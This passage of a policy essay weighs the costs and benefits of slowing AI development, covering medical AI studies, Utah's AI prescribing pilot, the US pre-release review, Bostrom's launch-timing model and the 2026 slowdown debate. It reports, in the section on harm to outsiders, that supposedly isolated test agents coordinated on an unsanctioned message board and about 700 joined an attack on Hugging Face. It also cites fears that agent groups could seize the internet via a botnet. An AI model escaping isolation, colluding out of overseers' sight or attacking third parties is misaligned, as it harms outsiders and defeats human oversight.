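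The blind testers got much of what they wanted without a public fight. Their request was narrow, their organisation was already OpenAI's partner, and OpenAI could grant the request through one app without changing the model for everyone else. It also helped that the testers could explain what was missing, since some had used the product for months and thousands more had joined by September. One wrote to thank the company, saying, "I never emotionally understood the power of a picture before this service."

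### Claims made for patients

In September 2026, several technology executives called for a worldwide slowdown in AI development, warning that AI systems could one day escape human control. Mika Newton replied on behalf of patients that November in *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives* (Newton, 2026). Newton runs a company that collects a patient's medical records from different hospitals and clinics. He cites a 2023 estimate from Johns Hopkins University that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 795,000 Americans a year. He argues that slowing down would mean accepting harm "we can count today" to avoid harm that may never happen.

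A delay is responsible only for those of the 795,000 deaths and disabilities that AI would have prevented in the meantime. A year's delay would result in about 8,000 deaths and disabilities if AI tools would have prevented one case in a hundred, which is still a large number, and about 80,000 if they would have prevented one in ten. The argument therefore depends on how well the tools work, and Newton cites two studies.

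The first study followed a system that watches hospital patients' vital signs and laboratory results for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Researchers at Johns Hopkins used it to monitor 590,736 patients in five hospitals. Among patients it flagged, mortality from sepsis was 18.7 per cent lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. The study was not a randomised trial, and clinicians may respond faster on a well-staffed ward or when the diagnosis is easier, so those patients might have done better anyway. The comparison also measures the value of responding quickly to an alert, not the value of having the system.

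The second study is stronger. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening either with AI support or with the usual method, in which two radiologists read each scan. Screening with AI support detected 29 per cent more cancers without more false alarms, and radiologists had 44 per cent fewer scans to read. More detection is only a surrogate endpoint, since some small tumours would never have caused harm. But most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours, the kind doctors want to find early, so at least some of the women very likely benefited.

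Neither study involved the kind of AI that worries the executives. The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use AI, and most do a single job, such as finding strokes on scans. Newton makes this point too, and asks anyone who wants to slow only the most advanced models to say so and exempt medicine. With that exemption, hospitals could keep the sepsis alarm and the breast-screening software, so his two examples would no longer count against a slowdown. Patients would still miss out on whatever advanced models might add, such as better diagnosis of rare diseases or faster drug discovery. That loss may be large, but neither study measures it.

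Newton also objects that the case for a slowdown "offers a scenario", whereas medical claims are tested in trials. Trials can seldom detect a rare disaster, so advocates of a slowdown have to explain how one could happen and why delay would make it less likely. Newton's question about who would be harmed by the delay is stronger, because the executives who propose it are not the patients in a community hospital without a sepsis alarm.

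Patients seem less enthusiastic than Newton, judging by a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026. Respondents were open to AI scheduling appointments or taking notes, but uncomfortable with it diagnosing illness or deciding insurance claims, even with a human involved (Heath, 2026, *Patients want a human in the loop for AI healthcare tools*). *Patients want a say over AI in their care*, from Becker's, reports that 81 per cent wanted to be told when AI helped make a diagnosis. According to Pew's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), people were often unsure whether their doctors used AI, and 53 per cent thought they had little or no say in the matter.

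In a separate poll for Ohio State University's medical centre, 42 per cent of Americans were open to AI in their care, down from 52 per cent in 2024 (HealthDay, 2026). Yet 51 per cent said they had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a professional (*Comfort with AI in healthcare declines as use rises*, also from Becker's). People may prefer AI tools they control to ones a hospital uses on them. PBS News also reports signs that some Americans ask chatbots for advice because they struggle to get medical care, so heavy use is not proof that patients prefer AI.

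None of these questions asked people to weigh a slower release against a missed diagnosis, so the polls support disclosure and choice much more clearly than they support delay. They also count against the claim that patients in general are demanding faster AI. Fight for the Future, an American digital-rights group, speaks for patients too. Its petition *Regulate AI in Healthcare* asks officials to restrict AI in medicine because of errors, racial bias and the misuse of health records.

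Utah has taken a more practical approach by letting AI prescribe a few drugs under supervision. The state already allowed one company's system to renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, which is a fairly cautious start because a doctor has chosen the drug before. On 5 October 2026 it went further and let an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes how supervision loosens as the number of patients grows:

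| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a sample every week |

The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. This is staged access with a fixed timetable, and how much Utah can learn from it depends on the number of patients. If the physicians find no serious mistakes among the first 100 patients, the true rate is probably below 3 per cent, and if they find none among 500, it is probably below 0.6 per cent. They would almost certainly miss a harm that affects one patient in 10,000, which is tolerable for acne creams but would not be for heart drugs. The timetable would be safer if it also depended on results, so that physicians stayed in charge after a run of errors among the first 100 patients.

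Utah began with acne patients, for whom a mistake would matter little, while the people in Newton's article may die waiting. Campaigners for early access to drugs usually begin with patients who have little to lose from trying them. Starting with acne makes sense while the tool's errors are still unknown, because an AI that recommends the wrong cream does limited harm and a physician can correct it. But what Utah learns from acne will be of little use to patients with sepsis or cancer, who will need trials like the Swedish one.

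## How far the drug and car cases apply to AI release

Regulators can treat an AI that prescribes acne cream much as they treat the cream, because the patient takes the risk, a physician can see the result, and Utah can end the pilot. A model that finds weaknesses in other people's software fits the older cases less well, because strangers bear much of the risk and nobody can withdraw the model once its maker has published the model's files. The table compares AI models with a drug and a robotaxi.

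| | Drug for a dying patient | Robotaxi | Hosted AI model | Open-weight AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the risk | Mostly the patient | Passengers and people on the street | Anyone from a single user to everyone online | The same people, with fewer safeguards |
| Can anyone undo the release? | Yes, but often after years | Yes, within weeks | Yes, quickly | No |
| Does use reveal the feared harm? | Only with a comparison group | Yes for injuries, not yet for deaths | Yes for common faults, hardly for a disaster | The same, but the maker sees little of the use |
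| Length of the delay | Years | Months to years | Up to 30 days for US review | The same, if the developer takes part |
| Can a regulator confine access to those who gain most? | Yes, by diagnosis | Only by area and fleet size | Yes, until rivals catch up | No |

### Harm to people outside the test

The risks of GPT-4o fell mainly on the people who talked to it, much as a drug's side effects fall on the patient. Other risks from AI models fall on outsiders. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluation group METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

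Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that more capable agents with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei runs Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, but he adds that Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents.

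The attack happened during a test, so a rule that applied only at release would not have prevented it. This is probably the biggest difference from the older cases. Before a drug goes on sale, the people at risk are mostly trial volunteers who have signed consent forms and are under doctors' supervision. Waymo put pedestrians at risk during its tests, but kept humans at the wheel for years. Hugging Face had not agreed to the test and was given no protection from it.

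Outsiders can also gain from AI, as pedestrians gain from a car that drives better than people do. When Anthropic's vetted partners repair software, they protect millions of people who have never heard of the scheme. Waymo's crash record shows a large net gain for pedestrians, but nobody has a comparable count of the attacks AI models have prevented and those they have helped carry out.

### Withdrawing a model

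A company can switch off a hosted model faster than California suspended Cruise's permits, and far faster than the FDA usually withdraws a drug. Anthropic took two models offline in June 2026 when the Commerce Department ordered it to, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o with two weeks' notice. But switching off a model stops only future use. An attacker who has already used it to find a security flaw still knows the flaw, and agents that had spread to hijacked computers would no longer depend on the company's machines.

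Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and its developer can't add a filter to the copies, so most of the study has to happen before the weights are published. A developer could do some of it by offering the model as a hosted service for several months and releasing the weights only if nothing alarming turned up.

### What use can teach

Kalra and Groves wanted driverless cars on the road early partly because engineers learn from the miles the cars drive. The same argument applies to common faults in AI models. Amazon's researchers reported the weakness in Fable 5 within three days of its release, and early users of Be My Eyes soon noticed it describing things that were not there.

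The argument is much weaker for disasters. Even Waymo's record is too short to show much about deaths. An AI model that could help cause a catastrophe might do no visible harm for years. The next model may also have abilities the present one lacks, so a safe year with one model is weak evidence about the next.

Amodei's essay suggests that studying strong models is a better source of evidence. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, and that studying them would have been like studying human psychology through bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. If he is right, researchers can learn a lot from a strong model under close supervision, and letting everyone use it would teach them comparatively little more.

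### A month against several years

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the US government would get access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis (October 2026), argues that the framework has become a licensing system in practice, because the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models that month and had OpenAI limit the release of its own.

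In the 1980s a new drug took about ten years to get through testing and FDA review, far longer than most people with AIDS survived. A 30-day wait is far shorter. If a new model would have prevented 1% of the deaths and disabilities that Newton attributes to diagnostic errors, about 650 preventable deaths and disabilities would occur during the wait. That is a serious loss, but patients would still have the previous model, whereas people with AIDS in 1986 had no approved AIDS drug.

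The delay from a fixed wait also does not accumulate. If a company releases a model every four months and keeps working during each review, its customers get every model one month late. A limit on the speed of development has a growing effect, because each model starts from a weaker predecessor. Someone who objects on patients' behalf to slowing development therefore has a much weaker case against the 30-day review.

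Thirty days would have been long enough to find the weakness in Fable 5 if Amazon's researchers had been among the testers, but it is far too short to observe a rare failure. It is also unclear how closely officials keep to the limit. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that the administration would not disclose how the framework operates, so developers and patient groups cannot tell how the government uses the time.

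### How long access can stay narrow

Doctors can limit a drug to people with a particular cancer, and Anthropic limited its strongest security model to organisations whose software many people depend on. Vetting works only until someone outside the group has a model that is just as good, and Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that cheap models will catch up. They start from an observed relation between the computing used to train a model, C, and its error in predicting text, L:

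L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The error falls quickly at first and then more slowly towards 1.7. The researchers assume that better chips make a fixed budget go 1.4 times further each year and better methods 2.8 times further, or 3.9 times together. Leading companies also increase their spending about 3.6-fold a year. Under these assumptions, the gap between a leader and someone who spends the same sum every year widens for a little over three years and then shrinks, because extra spending buys less and less. Running costs fall even faster. On the slowest estimate they use, the cost of a given result falls ninefold each year, so work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $12 in two years.

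Gundlach and his colleagues point out that this may not hold for newer training methods, which teach skills that human text does not contain, or in contests where a small advantage can decide the winner. Computer security is such a contest. Still, Anthropic expected rivals to match its security model within six to 12 months. Vetted access to AI therefore gives the vetted group a limited head start, and its benefit depends on whether the group uses that time to fix weaknesses. Expanded access to a drug has no such deadline, because a dying patient gains nothing from taking a drug before other people do.

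### Why Bostrom would accept a very high risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest argument for speed, though for AI systems much more powerful than today's. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, if only the interests of people already alive counted. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. Forgoing superintelligence is also dangerous, because about 170,000 people die every day without it.

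His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If a launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives an average of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Call the probability of failure x. Launching raises life expectancy if

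(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The average number of years is higher with the gamble whenever x, the chance of losing, is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent, because each person risks 40 years for a chance to gain another 1,360.

Nearly all of this tolerance for risk comes from the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, it would be 67 per cent. A reader who doubts that AI will abolish ageing should therefore reject the 97 per cent figure, but the highest acceptable risk would still be surprisingly high.

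### How long the model would wait

Bostrom also lets safety researchers reduce the risk while people wait. People then gain a safer launch, but some die before it. The formula in his appendix gives the level of risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death today (1/40), m₁ is the risk after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks the danger. If the danger falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105 and the answer is 19 per cent. At that point another year of research would lower the danger by about two percentage points, but about 2 per cent of people would die during the year who would otherwise have lived to benefit. The formula gives these results for other rates:

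| Yearly fall in the danger | Danger low enough to launch | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

The wait is shorter when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Other versions of the model take into account that most people care less about the distant future, or would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. These versions give longer waits, but seldom several decades.

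### Priority to the worst off, and a brief pause

People would disagree about the right launch date even if they all accepted the model. Suppose the danger starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Someone with 40 years left should wait about nine years, and someone with 60 years left about 13. Someone with ten years left should wait only four months and accept a danger of 48 per cent, because she is quite likely to die before a safer launch. Jake Seliger, who had months to live, would have had reason to launch immediately.

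Many ethical theories give extra weight to people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and that the old and the sick cannot wait for better odds. Giving these groups priority therefore makes the best launch date earlier. He rejects the opposite view, that people over 70 have already had a full life. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of their remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

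This depends on judging who is badly off by how their lives would go without superintelligence. If the launch fails, a child who dies at ten has had a far shorter life than a man who would have died of cancer at 75. Someone who prioritizes the people with the worst outcomes could reasonably want a longer wait.

Even so, Bostrom favours a pause of months or a few years between building a superintelligent system and using it fully. He summarises his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects researchers to learn fastest just after they build the system, because they can then test it directly, and to progress more slowly after about a year. Extra time just after the system is built would therefore improve safety more than the same time now.

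Bostrom also models safety tests in which a system's chance of failing equals its chance of causing catastrophe. If nothing changed between tests, a system with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe would pass three in a row 73 per cent of the time, one with a 20 per cent chance 51 per cent of the time, and one with an 80 per cent chance less than 1 per cent of the time. Such tests can stop a very dangerous launch but can hardly distinguish a 20 per cent risk from a 10 per cent one. He concludes that a developer should decide in advance how to respond to test results instead of fixing a launch date.

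A pause can also do harm. If governments impose one too early, people may conclude it was pointless and refuse the next one, or the work may move to armies and less careful countries. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use some of its lead to work on safety, though he notes that any such lead is a few months. The US review window comes just before release, the stage he considers most valuable, but 30 days is much shorter than the pause he would want for a superintelligent system.

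### What the calculation leaves out

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, says that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. A heart patient chooses her own operation, but a company that launches superintelligence imposes the risk on everyone. Häggström thinks a launch should need the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, but not of every person, because giving everyone a veto would amount to a ban. The access-first view of drugs also supports asking everyone, since Singer wants the individuals who bear the risk to decide, and with superintelligence they include everyone on Earth.

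Häggström also objects that the model counts only the well-being of people now alive, while many of them care about later generations and humanity's survival. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. Other critics made similar points online, and one proposed assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. Under that assumption, if the danger starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the model's optimal wait grows from eight months to nearly 11 years, and the danger at launch falls from 19 to 6 per cent.

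Bostrom replied to the online critics that he was not defending this narrow stance as correct and would not endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view, and that philosophers ordinarily work out the consequences of such components separately. He also argued that voters and governments place little weight on people who might be born thousands of years from now. The paper suggests that care for relatives roughly cancels out, since old people want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and young people want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. That does not answer Häggström's concern about people who have not been born. Häggström also fears that policymakers will quote the calculation without its limits. The paper does say that it supports no particular policy, but its surgery comparison will be repeated more widely than that disclaimer.

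Some critics questioned the range of outcomes. Bostrom counts a failed launch as death, but people might instead live in permanent servitude to an AI or its owners. If that life were as long as the good one and as bad as the good one is good, the acceptable risk in the simplest model would drop from 97 to 49 per cent. A footnote also allows x to stand for the share of humanity that a launch kills. Average life expectancy would then rise even if the launch killed 97 people in every hundred and gave the other three 1,400 years, because 3 per cent of 1,400 is 42. Few people would call that a good outcome for the 97, and the contractualist objection to adding up benefits across people is strong here.

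Other critics thought that medicine might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress against ageing would justify a longer wait, and suggested that weaker AI might help bring it about. Patients may therefore be better served if developers release medical tools quickly but take their time with the most powerful systems.

### The call for a slowdown

The dispute became public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On 12 September Amodei published his essay, which asked companies to improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the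 brakes*.

Amodei proposed measures short of a halt. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits, and their governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit them. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

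This conflicts with Bostrom's advice to move quickly now and pause later. Both think a delay is most useful when researchers have something realistic to study, but Amodei believes today's models are already realistic enough. He also fears that AI's growing role in building its successors will speed up progress so much that too little time is left at the end. If that happens, Bostrom's plan depends on people recognizing the last moment to pause before it passes.

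Opponents of a slowdown disputed the danger and the motives of the people warning of it. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wanted development to go "as fast as we can", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026). In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings* (2026), he called predictions of human extinction irresponsible and unscientific. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. David Sacks, his former adviser, argued that a slowdown would let China catch up, and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, people would know that it was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

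Sacks's test is too simple. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that the companies could slow down at any time but competition drives them on. On Olson's account of collective action, a company that slows down alone bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone, so it may sincerely want a common rule and still keep racing. The same reasoning gives the leading company a reason to like a rule that keeps its rivals behind. The media scholar Dave Karpf makes this objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He welcomes regulation but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go much further than the companies, with a compulsory pause and a ban on the most advanced AI.

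In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, resident evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a controlled pace for the most advanced models. The speed limits resemble Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap on how fast a technology may spread, but would apply to development as well as use. Covering development seems right, given that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

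### Who spoke for the people who would benefit

Executives argued both for AI's benefits and for slowing it down. Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He had himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. These experiences gave him reasons to want AI developed quickly, but he still asked for slower development. He also has commercial reasons to want speed. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told prospective investors AI could cure cancer within a decade, a timetable that doctors and the German politician Karl Lauterbach called impossible.

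Huang sells chips to AI companies. Newton, who runs a medical-records company, concedes that critics inside medicine have a better argument than the executives. Nurses marched in American cities in 2025 against monitoring tools that they said contradicted their judgement and flooded them with false alerts. Newton thinks hospitals were right to scale back such tools.

Patients were much less prominent than they had been in the AIDS campaigns. In the newsletter essay *Come With Me If You Want To Live*, Zachary (2026), a cancer survivor, mocks the rush to build AI products for cancer patients and asks whether anyone checked that patients wanted them. He was writing about apps, but the question also applies to the slowdown.

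Part of the explanation is that the people who would gain most from faster AI progress do not yet know that they would. ACT UP's members knew that they had HIV and which drugs they wanted. A woman who will develop pancreatic cancer in 2033 has no reason yet to join a campaign, and no particular model to ask for. People like her are as scattered and as hard to organise as the people who might suffer in an AI disaster, and may well be among them. The computer-security professionals who wanted Fable 5 back fit the pattern of a concentrated benefit and a diffuse risk, but in the dispute over a slowdown both are diffuse, and the companies are the best-organised group on either side.
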